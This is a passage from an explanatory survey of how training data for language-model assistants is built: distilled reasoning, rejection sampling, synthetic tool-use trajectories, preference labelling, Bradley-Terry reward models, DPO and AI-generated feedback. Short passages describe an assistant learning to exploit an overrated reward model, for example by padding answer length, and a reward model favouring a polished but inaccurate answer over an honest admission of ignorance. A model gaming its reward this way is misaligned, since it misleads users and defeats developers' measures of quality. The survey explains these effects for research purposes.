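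Developers can also reverse the usual roles by keeping a human-written response and having a model write the instruction. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) took human-written web passages and had a model write an instruction that each passage would answer. A forum post on cooking risotto might become the response to "How do I stop my risotto from going gluey?" The model then selected the best pairs, and the researchers trained a stronger model on them and repeated the process. As with back-translation in machine translation, the trained model learns to imitate human writing. The method can't supply text that people rarely write down, such as a full record of their reasoning.

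### Distilled reasoning

Since 2025, many open instruction-tuning sets have consisted largely of such reasoning. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, set the pattern with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It first trained its base model on a small set of readable reasoning examples, then by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek then used the resulting model to generate data for another round of instruction tuning:

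1. The model produces several responses to each problem.
2. A program checks the final answers. Where no simple rule works, another model, DeepSeek-V3, compares the response with a reference answer.
3. DeepSeek keeps only correct responses. It also discards reasoning that mixes languages or contains long paragraphs or blocks of code, because such text was hard to read.

DeepSeek used rejection sampling, which keeps only the outputs that pass a check, to produce about 600,000 reasoning examples. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions, translation and other tasks, partly reused from the instruction-tuning set for DeepSeek-V3. For some of these, DeepSeek-V3 also wrote out reasoning before the answer, and human annotators checked the results.

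| Domain | Examples | Average tokens | Share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 56% |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 36% |
| Other science and engineering | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 1% |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 6% |
| Total | 804,745 | 5,355 | 100% |

The last column is calculated from the two before it. General tasks make up 22% of the examples but only 6% of the tokens, so if every token has equal weight in training, the set is overwhelmingly mathematics and code. The examples are also far longer than those in Wang and colleagues' set, where outputs averaged 19 words.

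Other companies soon adopted the recipe. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on post-training, Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B follow it closely. The book puts the initial set of readable examples at more than 100,000, but DeepSeek's paper mentions only thousands.

DeepSeek described what it did, but not which choices mattered most. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments to find out. In each, they changed one step of a pipeline, generated 31,600 examples, trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on them and averaged its scores on eight tests of mathematics, code and science. The table gives one example for each step.

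| Step | Choice for the final set | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of questions | One or two per field | For code, the best two sources scored 41.3 and the best sixteen 36.4 |
| Selection of questions | Hardest (code) or longest model response (mathematics, science) | 4% to 6% better than random selection for mathematics and code |
| Answers per question | 16 | For science, 35.7 with sixteen answers and 35.5 with one |
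| Selection of answers | None | For mathematics, 41.6 with a random half and 40.0 with a GPT model's check |
| Teacher | QwQ-32B | For code questions, 44.2, against 42.3 for DeepSeek-R1 |

Guha and colleagues' comparison of sources doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quality. They ranked the sources by individual performance and added them in that order, so each larger mixture also contained weaker questions. Their result, which appears to count against variety, is therefore compatible with Simula's, where broader coverage of a subject helped.

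Whether people or models wrote the questions made little difference. In mathematics, the best machine-written source scored 58.8 and the best human-written one 58.5. Having the teacher answer fewer questions sixteen times each worked about as well as having it answer many questions once, which is useful because good questions are harder to find than additional answers. The final set has 1.2 million examples but, with sixteen answers to each question, only about 75,000 questions.

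DeepSeek-R1 outscored QwQ-32B by 8 to 23 points on three of the tests, yet student models trained on QwQ-32B's output did better than those trained on DeepSeek-R1's. Guha and colleagues do not establish why, but the result means a developer can't choose a teacher by its test scores alone. QwQ-32B was also one of the main teachers for Olmo 3.

Some current recipes don't require a verifiable answer. NVIDIA selected chat responses for Nemotron 3 Ultra using subjective scores from a model, since there was no correct answer to check.

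### What sampling with a check keeps

A check on answers changes which questions remain in a data set. Suppose a model solves a certain prompt with probability *p*, and a developer samples *k* independent responses. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of keeping at least one correct response is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 0.2 and eight attempts, this is 83%. With *p* = 0.02 it is only 15%.

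If a collection has 1,000 prompts of each kind, about 832 of the easier prompts and 149 of the harder ones remain after sampling and a perfect check, so the share of easier prompts grows from half to 85%. If the developer keeps every correct response instead of one per prompt, the imbalance is greater, with an average of 1,600 correct responses to the easier prompts and 160 to the harder ones. To keep 83% of the harder prompts, the developer would need to sample about 88 responses to each.

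An imperfect check causes a second problem. Suppose it accepts every correct response and also 5% of wrong ones. The share of wrong responses among those it accepts is

0.05(1 − *p*) / [*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)]

The table gives both effects for eight attempts.

| Pass rate *p* | Prompts with a correct response | Wrong among accepted responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | over 99% | 1% |
| 0.5 | over 99% | 5% |
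| 0.2 | 83% | 17% |
| 0.05 | 34% | 49% |
| 0.02 | 15% | 71% |

The same checker is therefore reliable on easy prompts but nearly useless on hard ones, because hard prompts produce many more wrong answers that it can accept by mistake. At *p* = 0.02, about 44% of the prompts would have at least one accepted response, although only 15% would have received a correct one.

Davidson and colleagues use the general form of this calculation to predict how much a model can improve its data by checking its own answers. They ask the model separately whether an answer is correct and whether it is incorrect, because models tend to agree with whatever a question suggests. This check worked well on answers that the researchers had deliberately corrupted. It also raised accuracy when the mistakes were the model's own, but by less than predicted, likely because whatever leads a model to write a wrong argument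 often leads it to accept that argument on review. The check also had to reject more answers on harder problems to achieve the same gain.

Even a perfect check of the final answer does not verify the reasoning before it. A model that guesses on four-option multiple-choice questions will be right a quarter of the time, and rejection sampling keeps those correct guesses along with whatever reasoning came before them.

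Developers can counteract these effects by sampling more responses to hard prompts, limiting the number of responses they keep for each prompt, or removing easy prompts beforehand. Guha and colleagues take the last approach, using filters that favour questions a model rates as difficult or answers at length.

### Does checking the answers help?

Experiments have given mixed results on whether checking generated examples helps. Yu and colleagues gained 4.2 points from their check, while Guha and colleagues tried many ways of filtering answers and found none worth the loss of data. In tests by Davidson and colleagues, checking never hurt performance but improved it significantly on only one data set, where it rejected 3% of the examples.

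The training method explains part of the disagreement. In reinforcement learning, as Yu and colleagues used it, the stored answer determines the reward for every attempt. In supervised training on long solutions, a wrong final answer is a small part of the example, so the student still learns from the sensible part of a 6,000-token response that is mostly sound but has a slip near the end. Wang and colleagues gave a similar explanation for their own noisy data, most of which was at least partly correct or in the right format.

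A filter that removes wrong answers also removes the questions the teacher most often gets wrong, which may be the most instructive. This loss probably matters too, and it could roughly cancel out the benefit of correct answers. Guha and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but it fits their finding that selecting harder questions helped while selecting better answers did not.

These results come from fairly capable teacher models and from tests of mathematics, code, science and similar subjects, so they do not show that errors are harmless elsewhere. A wrong dose in a medical answer, for example, is short and may have no useful reasoning around it.

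### Synthetic tool use

Assistants that search databases, edit files or place orders need training examples with several steps. Each example, often called a trajectory, contains a user's request, the assistant's call to a tool, the tool's output, any further calls and a final message. A user might ask the assistant to buy rice for a risotto for ten people. The assistant searches a shop's catalogue, finds that rice comes in 500 g bags, orders two and confirms the purchase. Few such examples exist in public, because people don't normally shop by giving written commands to a program.

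The Chinese developer Moonshot AI described a pipeline for generating tool-use trajectories in *Kimi K2* (2025). It collected more than 3,000 real tool descriptions from the code-sharing site GitHub and had models generate over 20,000 more. Models then wrote thousands of assistant profiles with different sets of tools, along with tasks for each profile and success criteria for each task. To produce a trajectory, one model played the user, another played the assistant, and a simulator supplied the tools' replies. The simulator tracked earlier actions and sometimes returned an error, so the data included recoveries from failure. A judge model compared each trajectory with the criteria, and Moonshot kept only the successful ones.

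This method also samples outputs and checks them, but almost everything in the record is synthetic, including the environment the assistant acts in. If the simulated shop accepts an order in a format that a real shop would reject, the judge model may not flag the error, and the student model learns a command that fails in practice. For programming tasks, Moonshot also used real computing environments that run the software and test whether it works. These take more work to set up, but they give the assistant the replies it would get in actual use.

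Successful trajectories take more attempts to sample than correct single answers because errors accumulate. If an assistant gets each call right 90% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it completes a task with ten calls in 35% of attempts and a task with thirty calls in only 4%. Eight attempts per task would yield at least one success for 97% of the ten-call tasks but only 29% of the thirty-call tasks. Without extra attempts on long tasks, the finished set will contain mostly short ones.

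## Where do the responses that people compare in preference labelling come from?

"Human preference data" usually means human labels on responses that models wrote, and models often wrote the earlier replies in the conversation too. The developer chooses the models and how to sample from them, which limits the responses annotators can prefer.

Some data sets compare human writing. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes the Stanford Human Preferences data, which contain 385,000 comparisons between comments on 18 Reddit forums. A comment counts as preferred if it appeared later than the other but got a higher score. Some of Meta's data for Llama 3 combine model writing with human editing. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), these records rank an edited response above two that models wrote.

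### From a prompt to a stored preference

Most projects follow the same steps:

1. Choose the prompts. Annotators can write them, or the developer can take them from user logs or public collections.
2. Choose the models to sample. These may be one model, several versions of it or unrelated models.
3. Set the temperature. A higher setting varies the wording more, though not always the substance.
4. Draw the candidates. Some developers draw more than they need and have a model discard the weaker ones.
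5. Show the candidates to an annotator, who picks one, ranks them or rates them.
6. Store the prompt, the candidates and the choice. Many developers drop ties at this point.

For the risotto question, a developer might sample the same assistant twice at a temperature of 1. Both responses give 750 g, but only one shows the calculation, and the annotator marks it as slightly better. Unless the developer adds more fields, the stored record doesn't identify the model or the temperature.

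### How documented projects drew their candidates

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, an early assistant. About 80% of the prompts for its reward model came from customers trying earlier versions on OpenAI's website, and hired labellers wrote the rest. Most of the responses came from versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI had already trained on human-written answers. A few came from versions that had also gone through reinforcement learning.

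*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected preference data in three batches, using better models each time. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two responses at every turn. The first batch came from a model that behaved much like a base model prompted with sample dialogues. For the second, the researchers usually drew 16 samples from this model and used an early reward model to pick the best, so a model had scored the responses before people compared them. The third came from models trained by reinforcement learning, which the researchers updated roughly every week for about five weeks.

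Each choice also affected the next pair of candidates, because the conversation continued from the chosen response. For the harmlessness data, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response. Bai and colleagues concluded that this taught the assistant what to avoid, but not how to reply thoughtfully to a harmful request.

For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's annotators wrote a prompt and then compared responses from two variants of the model, sampled at varying temperatures. In a manual check of 180 instruction-tuning examples, Meta found that the model's answers were often competitive with those written by annotators, so it stopped at 27,540 written examples and put more of its annotation effort into comparisons.

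Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) generated the responses in *HelpSteer3-Preference* with 17 models, using two different models for each prompt. They chose models whose terms permit commercial use, so licensing helped determine which responses people saw. They also used these models to replace ChatGPT's earlier replies in the conversations that supplied the prompts. The more than 6,400 annotators could search the web but not use a language model, so the judgements were human even though models had written most of the text they read.

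Other projects have used anything from one model to dozens. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Community Alignment, a data set with annotators in five countries. A single Llama 3.3 model wrote all of its candidate responses, according to *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026). For PRISM, an older data set, 21 models supplied the candidates for the first turn, and the winning model then wrote all the candidates for the rest of the conversation. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) analyses a 2025 release from the public voting site LMArena that covers 53 models.

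| Data | Source of the candidates | Shown at once | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Versions of GPT-3 | 4 to 9 | 33,207 prompts |
| Anthropic, first batch | One model with 52 billion parameters | 2 | 86,000 comparisons |
| Anthropic, second batch | Best of several samples from that model | 2 | 54,000 comparisons |
| Anthropic, third batch | Successive models trained by reinforcement learning | 2 | 22,000 comparisons |
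| Llama 2 | Variants of Llama 2 | 2 | 1,418,091 comparisons |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 17 models from several developers | 2 | 40,476 comparisons |
| Community Alignment | One Llama 3.3 model | 4 | 233,319 comparisons |

Less is public about newer commercial assistants. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), for example, found no figures for the scale of Anthropic's human feedback after the 2022 work.

### How choices become scores

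A reward model has to turn these choices into a score for each response. Developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a score *r* and assumes that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(*r*_A − *r*_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

Training minimises −log σ(*r*_chosen − *r*_rejected), which is small when the chosen response scores much higher than the rejected one. If the reward model scores the correct risotto answer, A, one point above a vague one, B, the predicted chance that annotators will choose A is σ(1), or about 73%.

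| Score gap, A over B | Chance that A wins | Loss if the annotator chose A | Loss if the annotator chose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 5.007 |

Adding ten points to every score would change none of these numbers, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that human-written answers averaged 0. Meta's annotators also stated how much better the chosen response was, and the loss subtracted a larger margin from the score gap when the preference was clearer. With a margin of 1, a gap of 1 has a loss of 0.69 instead of 0.31, so training pushes the two scores further apart.

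Ranking several responses at once produces more pairs. *K* responses form *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. InstructGPT's 33,207 prompts would therefore yield between about 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs. But these pairs overlap heavily, since an annotator who ranks A above B and B above C has also ranked A above C. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one data set, the reward model trained on each response up to eight times in a single pass and overfitted, meaning that it fitted its training examples too closely to score new ones well. They solved this by processing all the pairs from each prompt together.

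The formula also assumes that a single set of scores fits everyone. If half the annotators strongly prefer A and the other half strongly prefer B, the best fit gives A and B equal scores, just as if nobody had a preference.

### How reward models and DPO use the candidates

When developers use a reward model, the stored candidates influence the assistant only through the scores the reward model learned from them. If annotators preferred risotto answers that showed the calculation, the reward model may also give a high score to a paella answer that shows one, although no annotator saw it.

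*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which trains the model directly on the stored candidates. DPO uses the Bradley-Terry formula but scores each response by β log(π/π_ref), which measures how much more probable the response has become since training began. The gap between the two scores is the βΔ in the DPO loss. Because the loss depends only on this gap, it can fall even if both responses become less probable, as long as the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor.

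In practice, β is often between 0.03 and 0.1, according to *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025). At 0.1, a score gap of 1 requires a Δ of 10, which means the chosen response must become about 22,000 times more probable relative to the rejected one. Making each token of a 200-token chosen response 5% more probable nearly achieves this.

Because DPO changes the probability of the stored text, it matters who wrote the preferred response. Pan and colleagues show that DPO is close to ordinary instruction tuning when the chosen responses stay fixed and the model in training supplies the rejected ones. They used AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares each answer with a reference answer and the win rate is adjusted for length. DPO raised the win rate from 12.7% to 37.6%, and instruction tuning on the chosen responses alone raised it to 35.8%. If a stronger model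 wrote those responses, such training is effectively distillation, and this also affects how developers should report the pairs.

### How different should the candidates be?

When two responses are nearly equal, the label is close to random. If their true scores differ by 0.2, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that annotators will choose the worse response 45% of the time. People also contradict their own earlier choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of them. Slight preferences were particularly unreliable, so the researchers used only strong ones to test models.

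Reward models also have difficulty when the two responses are close in quality. On Meta's helpfulness data, the Llama 2 reward model matched annotators' choices on 80.7% of the pairs they had marked "significantly better", but on only 54.7% of those marked "negligibly better" or unsure. Better candidate responses also make people's choices harder to predict. Bai and colleagues' final reward model predicted 74% of the choices in new examples from the first batch, 70% in the second and 67% in the third.

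Developers often remove doubtful labels. Bai and colleagues left out comparisons with the weakest level of preference. *ResponseRank* (2025) ignores ties, which make up 26% of the annotations in the human-labelled data set it uses. For HelpSteer3, three to five people judged each pair. Wang, Zeng and colleagues kept the three closest judgements and discarded the pair if even those differed too much. Agreement in the finished data is very high (0.89, where 1 is perfect), partly because the filter removed the worst disagreements.

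When two candidates differ greatly in quality, the label is reliable, but a reward model may learn little from it. Once the model scores the better one five points above the other, the loss is only 0.007, and further training on the pair hardly changes the model. A thousand comparisons between a correct risotto answer and gibberish would not help it tell a good answer from a slightly better one.

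For DPO, however, wide gaps are often useful. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing which two of 30 models' responses to label for each prompt. A judge model supplied most of the labels. The researchers used each resulting data set to train an assistant by DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table gives the gains in percentage points, averaged over four tests for the assistant and measured on one test for the reward model.

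| How they chose the pair | Gain for the assistant | Gain for the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Two responses at random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Two responses predicted to be strong | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| One predicted to be strong, one weak | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Always Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Ettinger and colleagues used the pairing in the last row for Olmo 3's reasoning models. This pairing produced the best assistant but by far the worst reward model, which Melikidze and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety. A reward model can probably fit such pairs by learning to recognise the larger model's style, which helps little in judging other models' responses.

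Pan and colleagues' results suggest that wide gaps help DPO mostly because the better response in such a pair tends to be very good. Widening the gap while keeping the same chosen responses raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by only 0.8 to 1.4 points, while using better chosen responses with a similar gap raised it by 7.1 to 8.7 points. But their smallest average gap in score was 1.34, which corresponds to a 79% preference if the scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, so they did not really test near-ties. The table's poor results for pairs of strong responses suggest that a good chosen response is not enough if the rejected one is just as good.

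A site that ranks models needs different pairs of responses from those a developer needs for training. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), which describes LMArena under its earlier name, explains that the site matched similarly strong models more often because their order was the most uncertain. Its votes therefore probably include more near-ties than a developer would want.

Candidates can also be alike in ways that even a perfectly consistent annotator can't correct. Someone who tells a chatbot about a bereavement may want a reply that draws on their faith. If both candidates are secular, choosing between them can't show that preference. Zhang and colleagues sampled responses to everyday prompts from 21 models and found that, on average, only 15% of sets of four included at least one response with traditional values. Raising the temperature did not reliably help. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) likewise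 found that different models give similar answers to open-ended questions.

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose asking one model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values". This raised the share of sets of responses that included a traditional one to 60%. Models trained on these sets also learned varied preferences better than models trained on independent samples from 21 models. The researchers therefore used this method for Community Alignment.

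### Why developers keep collecting new candidates

A reward model is most reliable on responses similar to those it was trained on, but reinforcement learning moves the assistant's responses away from them. Suppose the better risotto answers in the data were usually longer because they showed the calculation. The reward model may then give higher scores for length itself, and the assistant may learn to write answers three times as long as any that annotators compared. The data contains no labels for answers that long, so nothing in it corrects their scores.

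Bai and colleagues measured this effect by splitting their comparisons in half and training a reward model on each half. They then trained an assistant with the first reward model and scored the assistant's responses with both. The scores agreed at first, but after about 150,000 training samples the first reward model gave clearly higher scores than the second. The assistant had learned to write responses that the first reward model overrated.

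Human writing can also be unfamiliar to a reward model. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models scored a polished but inaccurate explanation of American elections much higher than an honest "I don't know". They suggest this may have happened because people wrote both responses, while the reward models had learned only from text written by language models.

Developers usually address this problem by collecting new comparisons with the latest version of the assistant. Meta did this every week for Llama 2. Bai and colleagues tested the benefit by training assistants on two data sets of equal size, one with about 44,000 comparisons from the first batch and the other with about 15,000 from each of the three batches. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the assistant trained on the mixture, so the improvement did not come from having more data.

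Meta collected comparisons for Llama 3 over six rounds. It trained the reward model on all of them but used only the latest batches for DPO. This makes sense because a reward model can still learn what people like from an old pair, whereas DPO would use the pair to change the probability of responses that the current assistant may no longer write.

### Should the candidates come from the model in training?

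Experiments with capable models mostly favour on-policy candidates, which the model in training writes itself. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), from Google DeepMind, found that methods that sample new responses during training clearly outperform those that use stored responses. Neither the quality nor the coverage of the stored data explained the gap by itself. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) compares several training methods and also argues for on-policy sampling.

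Weaker models can do better with other models' responses, at least at first. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models by DPO with both kinds of candidates. The off-policy candidates came from an existing collection of other models' responses. The same model judged all the pairs, so the choice of judge can't explain the differences. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

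| Candidates used in training | Llama 3 8B | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Off-policy | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| On-policy | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Off-policy, then off-policy again | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Off-policy, then on-policy | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |

Llama 3, the strongest of the three at the start, always gained more from its own responses than from other models' responses. Zephyr gained more from other models' responses in the first round, but more from its own in the second. Phi-2 got worse when it was trained on its own responses after a round on other models' responses. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model needs varied responses early in preference training and high-quality ones later. A weak model's own responses may all be poor in similar ways, so choosing the best of them gives it little to learn from.

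A small share of on-policy responses may be enough. Pan and colleagues used them as the rejected responses in 10% of their data. This raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the chosen responses were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when the chosen responses were poor. Increasing the share to 20% brought no further gain.

With on-policy candidates, each new version of the assistant needs new responses and new labels. People can't label responses as fast as a model can write them, which is one reason developers also use models as annotators.

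## What changes when a model also gives the preference label?

With AI feedback, a judge model replaces the human annotator in deciding which response is better. The prompts, the candidate responses and the later training can stay the same. A 2026 review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, treats the judge as a proxy. Training on its labels estimates how likely the judge is to prefer response A to response B, rather than how likely people are to prefer it. This estimate is much cheaper than one based on human labels, but its usefulness depends on how well it matches the human one and what kinds of mistakes it adds.

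### Labels from written principles

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used model labels to make an Anthropic assistant less harmful. They wrote 16 short principles, such as one that favours what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. In the first stage, a model rewrites its own responses:

1. An assistant trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to provoke harmful behaviour, such as a request for help hacking a neighbour's wifi.
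2. A program draws a principle at random and asks the assistant to criticise its answer accordingly.
3. The assistant revises the answer. Steps 2 and 3 run four times for each prompt.
4. The researchers train a base model on the revisions, together with ordinary helpful responses.

The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models revised about as well without them.

The second stage produces the preference labels. The newly trained model writes two responses to each prompt, and a separate model sees them as options A and B in a multiple-choice question that includes one of the principles. The label is the probability this model gives to each letter. If *q* is its probability for A, the reward model minimises

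−*q* log σ(*r*_A − *r*_B) − (1 − *q*) log σ(*r*_B − *r*_A)

This loss is lowest when σ(*r*_A − *r*_B) equals *q*. That means a score gap of 2.2 for a label of 0.9 and only 0.4 for a label of 0.6, while a label of 1 pushes the scores apart without limit. Probabilities worked much better than simple verdicts of A or B. When the judge reasoned in writing first, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and restricting them to between 0.4 and 0.6 gave better results.

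Models supplied 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness, but the reward model also learned from 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so people still provided 43% of the labels. Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for both qualities. But the test favoured it, because these crowdworkers were told to prefer a response that explained its objection to an evasive one, while the workers who provided the older human labels had judged only harm and often rewarded evasion. Part of the difference may therefore come from the instructions rather than from whether people or models gave the labels.

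### Scores from a strong judge

In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) applied AI feedback to a much wider range of requests. For each of 63,967 prompts from six public data sets, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17 and collected a response from each. OpenAI's GPT-4 then scored each response from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It scored the four responses together, following a written description of each score, and gave reasons. Four responses form six pairs, so the data could have yielded 383,802 comparisons. The published set has 340,025, presumably because the other pairs were ties.

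A reward model trained only on these labels predicted 66.8% of human choices, averaged over four data sets. Adding human-labelled data raised the average to 71.0%, but much of that gain was probably because the added data came from the same collections as three of the four test sets. On the fourth, which supplied no training data, accuracy was 65.1% without the human labels and 65.2% with them.

*Tulu 3* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, follows the same design with newer models and GPT-4o as the judge. The response with the highest average score becomes the chosen one, and a program picks the rejected one at random from those that scored lower. Invented scores for the risotto question show how this works:

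| Response | Instructions | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 g, with the calculation | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.00 |
| 750 g | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.75 |
| About 1 kg should be plenty | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3.00 |
| A full recipe without quantities | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2.75 |

The first response is always the chosen one. In a third of draws, the rejected one is the second response, which is nearly as good, so the model learns little from the pair except to show its work.

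The recipe also mixes on-policy and off-policy candidates. Of the 271,409 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model, one subset of 19,444 matched a response from the model about to be trained with one from the pool. Including such pairs gave better results than using only other models' responses. The choice of judge made little difference. When five different judges labelled the same 10,000 prompts, the trained models' average scores on a set of standard tests ranged from 56.6 to 57.3.

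### Do AI labels train a worse assistant?

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) took response pairs that already had human labels and had PaLM 2 L, a large Google model, label them again. They trained one reward model on each set of labels, then used each reward model to train a small assistant by reinforcement learning. Human evaluators compared the results with the assistant before this training.

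| Test | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Replies to sensitive prompts rated harmless | 76% | 88% |

The starting model's replies were harmless 64% of the time. When evaluators directly compared the two trained assistants on the first two tasks, they had no significant preference. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

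PaLM 2 L agreed with the human labels on 78% of the summary pairs on which the annotators were highly confident. Counting only those pairs makes the model look more reliable in comparison with people, who agree with each other on 73% to 77% of summary pairs.

Using much less accurate labels made little difference to the trained assistant. The smallest PaLM 2 model agreed with people on only 62.7% of the summary pairs, yet evaluators preferred the assistant trained on its labels to the starting model 68% of the time. That was not significantly less than the 71% for the assistant trained on the large judge's labels. A reward model learns from thousands of pairs, so it can learn a general preference even if many individual labels are wrong.

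Lee and colleagues also had the judge score responses directly during reinforcement learning. This removed the need for a separate reward model, which can fall out of date as the assistant changes. Evaluators preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over those from a version with a reward model and a judge of the same size. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers now also give judges written criteria for each task, and this extends reinforcement learning to tasks without a checkable answer.

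### Pairs that need no judge

A developer can also label a pair without having a person or model compare the responses. *Tulu 3* did this for nearly 20,000 pairs by deliberately creating a flawed response. A model relaxed one of a prompt's requirements, such as "answer in one sentence", and answered the new version. That answer was used as the rejected response to the original prompt.

A simpler way to label a pair of responses is to always prefer the one from the larger model. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue that a student model can learn from the difference between two responses even if both are worse than its own. They first showed this with a trivial quality, the number of bold section headings in a response.

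| Training | Average number of bold sections |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate responses with three sections | 4.4 |
| Prefer three sections to two | 81.1 |
| Prefer three sections to three | 6.1 |
| Prefer two sections to three | 1.1 |

Imitation training moved the model towards three sections, but preference training favoured more sections, and the model then produced far more than any example in the data had.

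A further experiment replaced the preference data in the Tulu 3 recipe with pairs in which Qwen 2.5 3B wrote the chosen response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote the rejected one. The 3B model was about as capable as the student, yet the student's average score on 11 tests rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original data, which GPT-4o had labelled at a cost of about $10,000, gave 63.0. When GPT-4o labelled the new pairs, it preferred the 3B model's response in 80.5% of them, and training on its labels gave 62.9.

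The label here contains no information about the individual response. The signal comes from whatever made the 3B model better than the 1.5B one, including any human writing and judgement in their training. A judge model's labels also come from earlier training, and Lee and colleagues note that training a reward model on them is a form of distillation. Both methods still rely on people's contributions but make them hard to see.

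It is less clear what the student learns from the difference. Correctness seems to be only part of it. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) trained a model on pairs of mathematical solutions, grouped by whether each solution was right. Every combination raised the model's score, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, even when the chosen solution was wrong and the rejected one was right. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026), the size rule agreed with the reference answers on about 66% of the reasoning pairs in which only one response was correct. In most pairs, both responses were wrong, so the reference answers could not separate them.

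The rule also sometimes fails. In Geng and colleagues' tests, labelling the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's responses as preferred over those of the 32- or 14-billion one made the student worse. They suggest that both responses were far better than the student's own, so training against the rejected one discouraged good behaviour. They also found that improving the chosen responses brought little further gain once they were as good as the student's own. Pan and colleagues, by contrast, found that the quality of the chosen responses mattered most.

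For Olmo 3's chat model, unlike its reasoning models, the developers also used a judge. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that the chat model's data combined 125,000 size-rule pairs, 125,000 pairs that GPT-4.1 selected from the responses of 23 models, and 10,000 pairs from longer conversations.

A recent study supports mixing in judged pairs. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that a fixed pair of models gives the student a shortcut. If the larger model shows some feature of style in a share *p_c* of its responses and the smaller one in a share *p_r*, someone who sees only that feature can guess the label with accuracy

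½ + ½ |*p_c* − *p_r*|

If the larger model uses bold text in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 20%, bold text alone predicts the label 80% of the time. More data from the same two models does not help, because it has the same bias. With a varied pool of models, the one that uses more bold text is not always preferred.

Qwen3 4B wrote longer responses than Qwen3 0.6B in 82% of pairs, while in a data set built from many models and a judge, the chosen response was longer in 55%. For one pair of models, formatting alone was enough to distinguish every chosen answer to grade-school maths problems from the rejected one. Training a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model on the judged data raised its average on four tests by 4.8 points, while training it on responses from fixed pairs of models lowered the average by 0.1 points. Data from nine models without a judge worked better than fixed pairs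 for three of four student models, but was still much less effective than the judged data.

These results conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, who found that the simple rule worked as well as judged data for students with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The two groups used different students, prompts and generators, so the cause of the disagreement is unknown. The rule appears less dependable than the first results suggested, especially for small students.

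### What do model judges get wrong?

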